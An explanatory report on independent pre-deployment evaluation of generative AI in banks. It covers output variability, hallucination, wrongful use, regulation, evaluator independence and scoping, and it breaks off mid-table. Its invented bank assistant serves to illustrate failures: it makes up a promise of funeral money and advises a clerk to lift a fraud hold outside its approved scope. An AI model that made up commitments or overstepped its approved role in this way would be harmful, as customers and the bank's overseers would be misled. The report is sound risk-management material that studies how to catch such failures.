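# Independent Model Risk Evaluation of Generative AI Before Deployment: Explainability, Error, Wrongful Use and Hallucination

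## Model risk in generative AI and the four questions an evaluator asks

In independent model risk evaluation, people who did not build a model and do not gain from its approval examine it before an organisation uses it. They try to establish how the model fails, how often it fails and whether its safeguards work. The practice comes from banking, where regulators have long expected someone other than the developer to examine the models that price loans or value securities. Banks usually call it model validation. For generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content, evaluators ask four questions. Can anyone explain the model's outputs? How often is the model wrong? Can people use it wrongly? Does it make things up?

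### How a language model produces an answer

A generative language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It starts from a prompt, the text it receives, which is usually a user's question together with instructions that a developer wrote in advance. The model uses the prompt to compute a score for every token that could come next. The program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the answer is complete, and no step checks whether the text is true.

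A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the first has a 73% chance of being selected. At 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At temperature 0, the program skips the draw and always takes the most probable token.

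The same question can therefore get different answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked one of Google's smaller models 50 times, in a fresh session each time, to name the best music album ever. At temperature 0.8, the model named one album in 90% of the runs and a second album in the other 10%. At temperature 2.0, the split was 82 to 18. The best album is a matter of taste, but the model uses the same random sampling to answer a question about a bank fee.

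Answers often vary even at temperature 0, which should remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to a hundred billion billion and then subtracting a hundred billion billion gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' questions in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so the load from other users can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite a Thinking Machines test in which a large model at temperature 0 gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports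 that the problem is worse in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change all the steps that follow.

Khatchadourian and Franco, of IBM, also ran their own test on financial tasks, with five models and 16 runs per condition. At temperature 0, two small models returned identical text every time, while the largest did so in only 12.5% of runs. At temperature 0.2, database queries stayed stable, but answers drawn from banks' annual filings matched in only 25% to 75% of runs, depending on the model. One run is therefore weak evidence about a system's behaviour. Khatchadourian and Franco count a single changed character as a difference, however, so these figures do not measure how many of the varying answers would have misled anyone. An evaluator also cannot always lower the temperature. Google ignores custom values on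 one of its 2026 models, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same of an Anthropic model.

A model's answer depends on the wording of the request as well as on chance. In a second experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino gave the model a borrower with an income of €60,000, yearly debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments, along with rules under which a debt ratio between 30% and 50% means medium risk. The ratio is 40%, so the right answer is "medium". They phrased the request five ways and ran each version 100 times at every temperature. How often the model wrongly answered "high" depended strongly on the phrasing, and telling it to review the ratio did not help. Under one phrasing, the model began some answers with "high risk" and corrected them a few lines later, so it was right every time only if the researchers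 graded the whole answer rather than the first line. Answers with different wording can also mean the same thing. When the researchers asked for the album in 20 words, 50 runs at temperature 0.8 produced 23 distinct texts, all naming the same album.

Many business uses also add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches passages from a document store and the model then answers from them. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, give retrieving and summarizing internal policy documents as a typical use in banks.

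Take an invented assistant of this kind. A bank wants its branch staff to type in questions and receive answers drawn from the bank's own policy documents. It expects 50,000 questions a month, on five topics (all figures and answers in the example are invented):

| Topic | Share of questions | Questions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | 40% | 20,000 |
| Cards | 25% | 12,500 |
| Lending | 20% | 10,000 |
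| Bereavement and powers of attorney | 10% | 5,000 |
| Sanctions and fraud holds | 5% | 2,500 |

If one answer in a hundred were wrong, staff would receive 500 wrong answers a month. How serious a mistake is also depends on the topic, and errors on rare topics can barely affect the average. An assistant that failed every question on sanctions and fraud holds but answered all the others correctly would still be right 95% of the time.

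The evaluator examines the system under test, which is the model together with its prompt, document search, filters, settings and human review, as the bank will deploy it. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) takes the same position for finance in general, on the grounds that a bank approves the whole application, not the bare model. The album experiment gives a small demonstration of why, because the model stayed the same and only the way it received the instruction changed. A separate message stating that the user disliked the favourite album cut its share to 4% at the highest temperature. When the researchers put the same statement into one prompt with the question, or into an uploaded file, the album never appeared in 300 runs.

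### Model risk and its two sources

The standard definition of model risk comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The guidance defines model risk as the possibility of harm from decisions based on model outputs or reports that are "incorrect or misused". US regulators replaced it in April 2026 with a text that excludes generative AI, but the field still uses the vocabulary of the older definition.

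The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower defaults. The inputs could be matters of judgement, but the output had to be a number. An assistant that answers in sentences falls outside that definition, although a footnote asked banks to keep more qualitative methods under rigorous control too. The definition of model risk, however, depends on decisions and their consequences, and a clerk who quotes a customer a fee from an assistant's answer is making a decision based on a model's output, just as a loan officer is.

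The agencies name two main sources of model risk. A model may contain fundamental errors and produce inaccurate outputs, or people may use a sound model incorrectly or inappropriately. The four questions follow from these two sources, and the invented assistant can illustrate each.

The first example is an answer with no faults. A clerk asks what the bank charges to send money abroad from a branch. The current fee schedule sets the charge at £25 and waives it for premium account holders. The assistant gives the charge and the waiver, and cites the paragraph that contains both.

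Now suppose the document search fetches last year's schedule, and the assistant answers £20. This model error is material because it changes what the clerk tells the customer. The language model correctly reported the passage it was given, so the fault lies in the search or the document store. An evaluator who tested only the language model, with the right passage supplied, would miss the error.

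Hallucination is fluent content that is false or that the supplied sources do not support. It is a kind of model error, so it also belongs to the first source, but it deserves its own question because it is hard to notice. For example, when asked what a daughter must bring to the branch after her father's death, the assistant correctly lists the death certificate and proof of identity, then adds that the bank releases up to £5,000 for the funeral within 48 hours, a promise that no policy document contains. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn of text that gets the general trend right but badly misstates the details, especially financial figures.

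The second source raises the question of wrongful use, which covers use outside the approved purpose, by unapproved users, with unwarranted trust, or with intent to harm. For example, a clerk describes a particular customer's payments and asks the assistant whether to lift a fraud hold. The assistant summarises the policy accurately and concludes that the clerk can lift the hold. This is wrongful use because the bank approved the assistant for explaining policy, and the fraud team decides whether to lift a hold. Counting false statements would not reveal the failure, because everything the assistant said about the policy is true.

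Explainability helps the evaluator judge error, wrongful use and hallucination. Suppose a bank clerk asks the assistant whether a customer in the first month of a new job may apply for a personal loan. The assistant correctly answers that the customer may, given a signed employment contract, but it cites a paragraph about mortgages. A faithful explanation identifies what produced the output, and this citation does not. The clerk cannot use it to check the answer, which makes unwarranted trust more likely. The evaluator cannot tell whether the answer came from another passage or from patterns in the model's training text. If it came from the training text, the assistant may keep giving the same answer after the bank changes its lending policy, when that answer would be wrong.

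How much each failure matters depends on its cost as well as its frequency. Garcia-Lorite and Merino express this as an expected loss, which is the probability of each possible answer multiplied by the cost of acting on it, summed over all the answers. The arithmetic is simple, but the costs are hard to set because somebody has to decide how a wrongly lifted fraud hold compares with a fee misquoted by £5.

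### From the risks to the tests

The 2011 guidance divides validation into three elements. Evaluation of conceptual soundness examines whether a model's design and construction suit its purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still performs as intended once people are using it.

Outcomes analysis changes most when the output is text. An evaluator can check a credit model's default prediction against whether the borrower later repays. No later event reveals whether the assistant described the bereavement policy correctly, so someone who knows the policy has to read the answer and judge it.

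Bhattacharyya and colleagues, practitioners at the US bank Wells Fargo, worked through the three elements in March 2025 and matched the difficulties of generative models with tests. In outline, their framework runs as follows:

| Element | Difficulty | Proposed test or review |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Vendors disclose little about the underlying model | Review the literature on it and the reasons for choosing it |
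| | Data may be unrepresentative or leak personal details | Check sampling and labels, search for personal data, try to bypass the safeguards |
| | Prompts and settings can introduce risk | Review the reasons for each choice |
| | Nobody can readily explain the outputs | Trace each fact in an answer to its source |
| | Training data carry social biases | Compare outputs across groups of people |
| | A simpler method might do | Compare the system with alternatives |
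| Outcomes analysis | Outputs vary and have several dimensions of quality | Record all settings, measure the variation, score each dimension |
| | Performance may not carry over to new inputs | Alter inputs without altering their meaning |
| | Failures may cluster in certain kinds of input | Group similar inputs and look for weak areas |
| | The model may produce falsehoods | Run hallucination detectors and have people check a sample |
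| | The model may produce offensive language | Screen a large set of outputs |
| Ongoing monitoring | Quality may decline in use | Set limits on key measures and plan the response to a breach |

Much of this would be familiar to someone who validates older models, including the checks on data, comparisons with simpler alternatives and tests with altered inputs. The framework adds a review of prompts, measurement of variation between runs, and tests for hallucination and offensive language. Because people cannot read every output, Bhattacharyya and colleagues allow automated graders, which are programs that score outputs and are often language models themselves. They insist that people also grade a sample, to establish how far off the programs' scores are.

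The paper covers the four questions unevenly, giving the most attention to error and hallucination. On explainability, it acknowledges that tracing facts to sources accounts only for single answers, and that explaining a model's behaviour as a whole needs considerable further research. It lists wrongful use as a risk but, apart from attempts to bypass the safeguards, leaves it to controls on access and use, and the evaluator checks that these controls exist. Such a review might miss the clerk who asks about lifting a fraud hold, because the clerk has not bypassed any safeguard.

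The framework's three proposed scores for RAG systems could also miss the hypothetical fee error. They measure how many statements in the answer the fetched passages support, how well the answer fits the question, and how well the passages fit the question. The £20 answer could score well on all three because last year's schedule fully supports it and addresses exactly what the clerk asked. Catching the error would require comparing the answer with the current schedule.

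Practitioners disagree about how well traditional model risk management suits generative AI. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) concludes that existing risk controls, including model risk management, can still work for generative AI at its current stage. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) holds that traditional model risk management struggles with models so complex, unpredictable and opaque. The Wells Fargo framework is closer to the first view, since it keeps the traditional headings and replaces some of the tests under them, but it offers little evidence for either view. The paper proposes the tests without applying them to any system or reporting error rates, so readers cannot tell whether the full set finds more failures than a shorter one would. The framework's developers expect it to change substantially.

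## Who evaluates, under which rules, and how independent they must be

Banks usually divide responsibility for a model among three "lines of defence". The first is the people who build the model and the business unit that uses it. The second is a separate risk team, which normally validates the model, and the third is internal audit. A bank can also hire an outside firm or use tests by a public institute.

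| Evaluator | Who pays | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Second line | The bank | The bank's own prompt, documents, search, settings and logs, but only what the vendor discloses about the language model |
| Internal audit | The bank | The same material, plus the second line's test records |
| Outside firm | Whoever commissions the work, often the bank or the vendor | Whatever the contract allows |
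| Public institute | Taxpayers | Vendors' models, by agreement, but seldom a particular bank's system |

For the invented policy assistant, the second line has the best access to information. Its staff can open the document store, find last year's fee schedule still in it and ask the payments department which version applies. An outside firm would have to negotiate each of those steps. However, the second line and the developers have the same employer, so both can face pressure to launch.

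In their April 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC expect internal auditors to assess whether model risk management is rigorous, generally without repeating the validation. In the example, the second line would put questions to the assistant, and the auditors would check that the second line asked enough questions and that somebody acted on the results.

Outside firms can supply skills that a bank lacks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a developer's expertise. However, the Forum represents the companies being assessed, and they would use such assessments only "where appropriate". Brundage et al. (2026) argue that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

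Public institutes mostly study general-purpose models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which has ten members including the United States, the European Union and Singapore, has published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Such results can help a bank choose a model, but they do not measure whether the bank's assistant fetches the right fee schedule.

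### Effective challenge and a test of independence

Banking regulators such as the Federal Reserve and OCC want evaluators to provide "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who have the expertise, incentive and influence to get a model changed or stopped, and enough independence to stay objective. A skilled validator whose objections the product team can ignore does not provide effective challenge, and neither does a senior manager who cannot understand the tests.

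The 2026 guidance adds that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. This is sensible because a separate department can still approve whatever it receives. But an outsider can check an organisation chart more easily than rigour, and the same guidance warns about conflicting incentives between developers and validators. To judge independence under any structure, it helps to ask whether the evaluator uses its own test data, runs the tests itself, can publish its findings or take them to someone above the project, and is paid the same if it recommends rejection.

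Test data matter because developers can adjust a system until it passes the tests they know. If the assistant's developers gave the evaluator the questions they used while improving the prompt, a high score would be weak evidence that the assistant can answer the questions branch staff will ask. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, describes the common practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

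The evaluator also needs to run the tests, because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time. A developer who ran the bereavement questions five times and submitted the best set would misrepresent the model's performance without altering any answers. An evaluator who controls the runs can keep every output.

Inside a bank, an evaluator with the right to escalate can usually take concerns to a risk committee that can delay the launch. For an outside evaluator, the equivalent is the right to publish. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, used that right in May 2026 to publish a review of part of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and criticised, among other faults, the sample size and framing of a staff survey on which the argument relied.

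Evaluators can publish their work without disclosing everything. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would let evaluators withhold details that could help attackers or let future models train on the test. A bank's evaluator has a similar reason to keep some test questions from the developers, because the system may need to be tested again after a repair.

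Financial independence is the hardest condition to meet. An outside firm paid a fixed fee may still want the next contract, and a bank validator's bonus may depend on products launching on time. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropic money for assessments is unpredictable and insufficient. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but the industry would still provide the money, so it would matter who chose the evaluators.

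An evaluation that fails one of these conditions can still be useful. For example, a vendor's test results may show a weakness that the bank would otherwise miss. But results that a vendor selected and paid for are weaker evidence of safety than the bank's own tests.

### The rules as of December 2026

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose controls for them through their own risk management.

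The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the change, said that a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, would follow "in the near future". The agencies did not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

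The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems. The title is the US administration's new name for AI. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk, and internal audit and independent challenge. The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, and its illustrative risk tiers reflect consequences more than technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft text.

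The framework creates no requirements for banks, according to the law firm summary *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A bank may decide how independent its validation should be based on the possible harm, how much the outputs vary, how quickly the system changes and its reliance on vendors. For the invented assistant, the bank might call for light review because the assistant only informs staff, or for strict review because a wrong answer on sanctions could have serious consequences.

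*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that federal regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations by June 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its examiners. A US bank therefore has reason to keep evidence of an independent evaluation even though the model risk guidance does not call for one.

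Singapore chose a broader scope, with guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued them on 7 October 2026. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) gives the start date as 7 October 2027, with some sections following by 7 October 2028. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems come first. Those on controls over an AI system's life cycle, which matter most to an evaluator, follow in the second year. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will also answer for AI that third parties develop or run for them.

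Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. OSFI expects the depth of review to depend on a model's risk.

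The invented bank charges its fees in pounds, so the British rules fit it most closely. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024 to banks permitted to calculate capital requirements with their own models. One of the statement's five principles calls for independent validation. Its definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that answers in sentences. An international bank's assistant could count as a model in the UK but not in the US.

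The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The policy assistant would not ordinarily count as high-risk, but a version that the bank intended for judging loan applicants could. The Act lets providers of credit systems assess their own compliance, so a high-risk label does not guarantee an independent evaluation. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit, so a bank needs to confirm which date applies.

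### Access to a vendor's model

Most banks that build an assistant buy access to a vendor's language model instead of training their own. The interface accepts text and returns text. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, outside auditors of AI systems typically have only this kind of access and rarely see training data, code or training documents. They also tend to examine models in isolation from their actual use. A bank's evaluator can examine the model in use, because the bank controls everything around it.

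| Access | What the evaluator can find out |
|---|---|
| Interface alone | How often answers are wrong on the evaluator's own questions, how much they vary, whether rewording changes them, and whether particular attacks get past the safeguards |
| Vendor's documents | Which tests the vendor ran, which weaknesses it knows about, what kinds of data it used, and how it handles changes and customer data |
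| Vendor's internal data and staff | Whether the documents are accurate, what the model learned from, and what problems the vendor saw but did not report |

Interface tests can show a lot about the assistant. The evaluator can ask about the overseas payment fee in twenty different ways and compare every answer with the current schedule. It can find wrong answers without understanding the model's internal calculations. It can also discover that an old schedule caused the error without the vendor's help, because the bank holds both the schedule and the search records.

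Failures that the evaluator has not thought to test for are harder to find. A model might handle every test question on powers of attorney but fail on a kind of document that the vendor already knows it misreads. The vendor's test records could reveal this weakness at once. They could also help show whether the model had seen a published set of test questions during training, which would make a high score misleading. For an evaluator with access only to the interface, the best protection is to write new questions and keep them private.

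For the vendor models within their guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or method. They still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance and to validate it, using its own staff or outsiders. A bank buying a generative model could ask in its contract for what it needs to do the same, before it depends on the vendor. If the vendor refuses, the evaluator can report which conclusions are based on tests and which on the vendor's claims.

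METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much more an evaluator can see when the developer cooperates, and how much of that readers may still not see. It examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, not whether a product was ready for use. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

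In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

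METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know where the gaps are, but they cannot check METR's judgement against the missing evidence. On the four questions about independence, METR does well on pay and on the right to publish conclusions, but less well on data, since much of the evidence came from the company it was assessing.

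METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Deep access also does not always lead to heavy redaction. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

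### Using AI agents in the evaluation

An evaluator that uses AI agents to read documents, run tests and draft findings needs to know whether the agents add anything. A bank that introduces an agent often digitises its records and automates its tests at the same time, and those changes can reveal faults without any agent. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish the agent's contribution from the effects of those changes.

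The method compares three workflows. P0 is the bank's current practice. P1 keeps versioned evidence, runs a fixed set of automatic tests and requires certain steps before approval, all without a language model. P2 adds one agent task to P1. The agent can propose findings and further tests, but it cannot skip a required test, set the severity of a fault or approve a model. Comparing P1 with P0 measures the gain from better records and automation, and comparing P2 with P1 measures what the agent adds.

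For the second comparison, the agent earns credit for finding a fault only if P1 has not already reported it. If an automatic test could catch that fault in future, the bank adds the test to P1 before the next round. The agent keeps its credit for the discovery, but it has to find another fault to show that it is still useful.

To test the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an invented credit scorecard and planted five faults in them. P1 reports three of the faults, including a wrong weight that turns a declined application into an approval. It misses the other two. In one, the developer's note describes the default predictions as acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when 20 were expected.

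The trial used five simple scripts in place of AI agents. One always gave the correct response, and the other four imitated ways in which a reviewer can go wrong:

| Scripted behaviour | Faults found, of 5 | Faults found beyond P1, of 2 | Other failings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct response | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats P1's findings | 3 | 0 | None |
| Escalates everything | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
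| Reports harmless differences as faults | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms out of a possible 14 |
| Believes the developer | 3 | 0 | Accepts all 3 false statements |

A simple count of faults gave all four flawed scripts the same score, and P1 had already found every fault in that score. The researcher then added an automatic check of defaults by group to P1. After that, the script that repeats P1's findings found four of the five faults, though nobody had changed it. A bank that looked only at the total would have concluded that its agent had improved.

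The trial shows that the scoring can distinguish these behaviours, but not how a real agent would perform, because no language model took part. The same researcher designed the faults, the scripts and the scoring rules. Earlier versions of the test program passed all their own checks, 62 out of 62 in one case, but still contained defects that made results misleading. AI-assisted reviews led by the researcher found nine such defects, and an independent review might find more.

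A planned pilot would test one real agent on 12 independently written groups of cases. Even if the agent made no dangerous mistake in any group, its true failure rate could be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% would take 299 independent cases without a failure. The pilot therefore could not justify letting an agent work without close checking.

The agent also has to save enough staff time to pay for itself. The paper calculates the minimum number of hours it must save per validation as

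*h* = (*C*/*N* + *c*) / *r*

where *C* is the added fixed cost, *N* the number of validations, *c* the added cost of each validation apart from labour, and *r* the hourly cost of staff. With a fixed cost of $100,000, a further $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, the agent must save more than 67 hours on each of 10 validations, but only 14 hours on each of 50. The hours that people spend checking and correcting the agent's work count against the saving.

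The scorecard is a traditional model, but the same comparison could work for the policy assistant. An automatic test in P1 could check every fee in the assistant's answers against the current schedule and would catch the £20 answer, so an agent that reported the same error would earn no credit. The agent would earn credit for noticing that no policy document promises funeral money within 48 hours, if P1 had no test for unsupported promises.

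## Fixing the use, the version and the pass marks before testing

Before testing starts, the evaluator and the bank write down what the system is for, which version they will test and which results would stop its deployment. If they don't, developers can change the system during the tests, or the project team can decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

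Public benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, by staff of the financial consultancy Prometeia, explains why a language model's high scores on them do not justify approval. A benchmark usually tests the model alone, but the policy assistant also has to split documents into passages, search them, assemble a prompt and filter the answer. A fault in any of these steps can spoil the output, even if the model is strong. Suppose a model answers 98% of questions correctly when it receives the right passage, but the search finds that passage only 90% of the time. If every failed search led to a wrong answer, the system would be right about 88% of the time.

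Public benchmarks also leave out the bank's own products and documents. Even FinanceBench, a financial benchmark based on company filings, uses fixed questions with reference answers, whereas a clerk's question may be ambiguous or have no answer in the documents. Scores can also mislead when a bank changes models, because a newer model may score higher but cite sources differently or refuse different requests.

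The Prometeia paper proposes that evaluators examine five "pillars" instead:

- data, including the document store
- model design, meaning whether the model, search and prompt suit the task
- performance
- use and governance, including human oversight and monitoring
- IT architecture and implementation, including response times and behaviour under heavy load

Evaluators assess design and governance mainly by expert review, and the other three mainly by measurement. The evidence then supports approval, conditional approval or rejection. For the invented assistant, a data review could find last year's fee schedule before anyone asks the assistant a question.

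Benchmarks are still useful for comparing models and a first screening. If one candidate is much worse than another at reading figures in company filings, the bank has a reason to drop it before building anything. But the score does not measure how often the finished assistant will misquote a fee. The paper draws on Prometeia's experience and reports no measurements, so it is unclear how far benchmark scores usually differ from the finished assistant's performance.

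An evaluator who tests the whole system can still isolate its parts. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* recommends rerunning tasks with, for example, the search switched off or a fixed passage supplied. If the assistant gives the correct £25 fee once it receives the current schedule, buying a better language model would not fix the fault.

### The scoping document

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework for examiners suggests what a bank may document before deployment and after a material change. The list covers what the system should and should not do, who may use it, what data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person should review its work or suspend it. Adding the exact versions turns this list into a scoping document. The invented bank's might read as follows:

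| Line | Entry | What it means for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain the bank's current policies to branch staff | Current policy decides whether an answer is right |
| Forbidden uses | Deciding individual cases, such as whether to lift a fraud hold or grant a loan | The evaluator makes such requests and expects a refusal or a referral |
| Users | Branch staff, through their work accounts | Questions use branch staff's wording, and the evaluator also tries other accounts |
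| Data | Policy documents, no customer records | The evaluator tries to reach other data |
| Tools | Document search only | The evaluator confirms that the assistant cannot change accounts or start payments |
| Use of the output | A clerk reads the answer, can open the cited paragraph, and then acts or advises the customer | An error is material if it would change what the clerk decides or says |
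| Suspension | A named manager can switch the assistant off | The evaluator checks that the switch works |
| Model | The vendor's exact, dated version | Every result refers to this version |
| Prompt and filters | Numbered copies | Any edit creates a new version |
| Document store | A complete copy from the day testing starts | The evaluator can trace each answer to the documents available |
| Settings | Temperature, number of passages fetched, maximum answer length | The evaluator uses the settings planned for deployment |

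The purpose has to be narrow enough to settle disputes about which outputs are acceptable. If it were only "help staff with policy questions", the developers could count advice to lift a particular customer's fraud hold as a success. The forbidden uses should include those that staff will find tempting. A clerk with an impatient customer is more likely to ask whether to lift a hold than to ask for something unrelated to the job.

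The line on how the output will be used matters because the same text can carry different risks in different uses. A clerk who knows the fees may notice a wrong figure. If the bank later sent the answers straight to customers, it would lose that check, so it would need a new scoping document even though the model and the documents had not changed.

Freezing the versions ensures that all the results come from the same system. If the developers repair the prompt halfway through, the overall error rate will combine results from two systems and won't be accurate for either. They can repair it after the test and submit a new version. The frozen document store must also match the one the bank will deploy. If the bank removed last year's fee schedule from the test copy but left it in the live store, the test would miss the cause of the £20 answer.

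A vendor may offer only a model name that always points to its latest version. In that case, the evaluator can record the date of every run and repeat some early questions at the end of the test. If the answers differ by more than their usual variation, the vendor may have changed the model during the test.

Policies and models will keep changing after approval, so the scoping document should also state which changes require new tests. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, suggests matching the amount of retesting to the change. A new model provider or a wider purpose might need all the regression tests (repeats of earlier tests) and fresh simulated attacks, while a minor prompt edit might need only some of the regression tests. Testing minor edits less is risky if developers decide what is minor, because rewording alone changed the error rate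 in Garcia-Lorite and Merino's loan experiment.

### Rating the risk

The depth of testing depends on how much harm the system could do. Under the OCC's illustrative approach, a rating may reflect the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it. These factors explain why the OCC would be more concerned about a simple payment agent than an advanced drafting aid. One faulty rule can send money out before anyone looks, whereas an employee can delete a bad draft. Morrison Foerster lists other factors from the framework, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the scope of the system's permissions.

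A bank needs defined levels to apply such factors consistently. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores the greatest harm a system could cause on a scale from 1 to 10. A system that only looks up information scores 1, one that makes recommendations to a person with authority over consequential decisions scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation scores 10. A separate five-point scale measures autonomy, from human approval of every action to no review of individual actions.

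The policy assistant would score about 5 for harm, because clerks act on its answers. But *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates each factor separately on three levels. The assistant belongs at the lowest level for authority to act, since it only advises, and at the highest for "blast radius", the scale of potential harm, because staff in every branch use it and pass its answers to the public. Reversibility depends on the topic. The bank can correct a misquoted fee, but it may never recover money that a clerk releases to a fraudster. Averaging these ratings would hide the most dangerous combination, so it makes sense to rate sanctions and fraud holds separately.

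Human oversight is easy to overrate. The OCC framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. The clerk appears to be in the loop, but may read an answer aloud without opening the cited paragraph. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives credit for human approval only if the approval log shows that it is substantive. It adds that a highly autonomous system with a tested safe state may be safer than a less autonomous one with an unreliable human fallback. Until the bank has evidence that clerks check answers, the cautious assumption is that many do not.

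*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detecting or reversing errors cannot be enough when a harm is both irreversible and larger than the bank is willing to accept. In that case, either the agent must lack permission to cause the harm, or the action must go through a separate, non-agentic path with its own authorisation. The policy assistant cannot lift a hold, but a clerk who believes its wrong answer may still lift one. The bank would therefore have to restrict the clerk's permissions too, for instance by letting only the fraud team release holds.

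### Turning risks into tests

A risk rating indicates how much to test but not what to test. Zhou proposes six categories of risk, each with its own kinds of test, based on published research and on experience with an assistant in clinical research software. They carry over to the bank's assistant fairly easily:

| Risk category | Main kind of test | Example for the bank's assistant |
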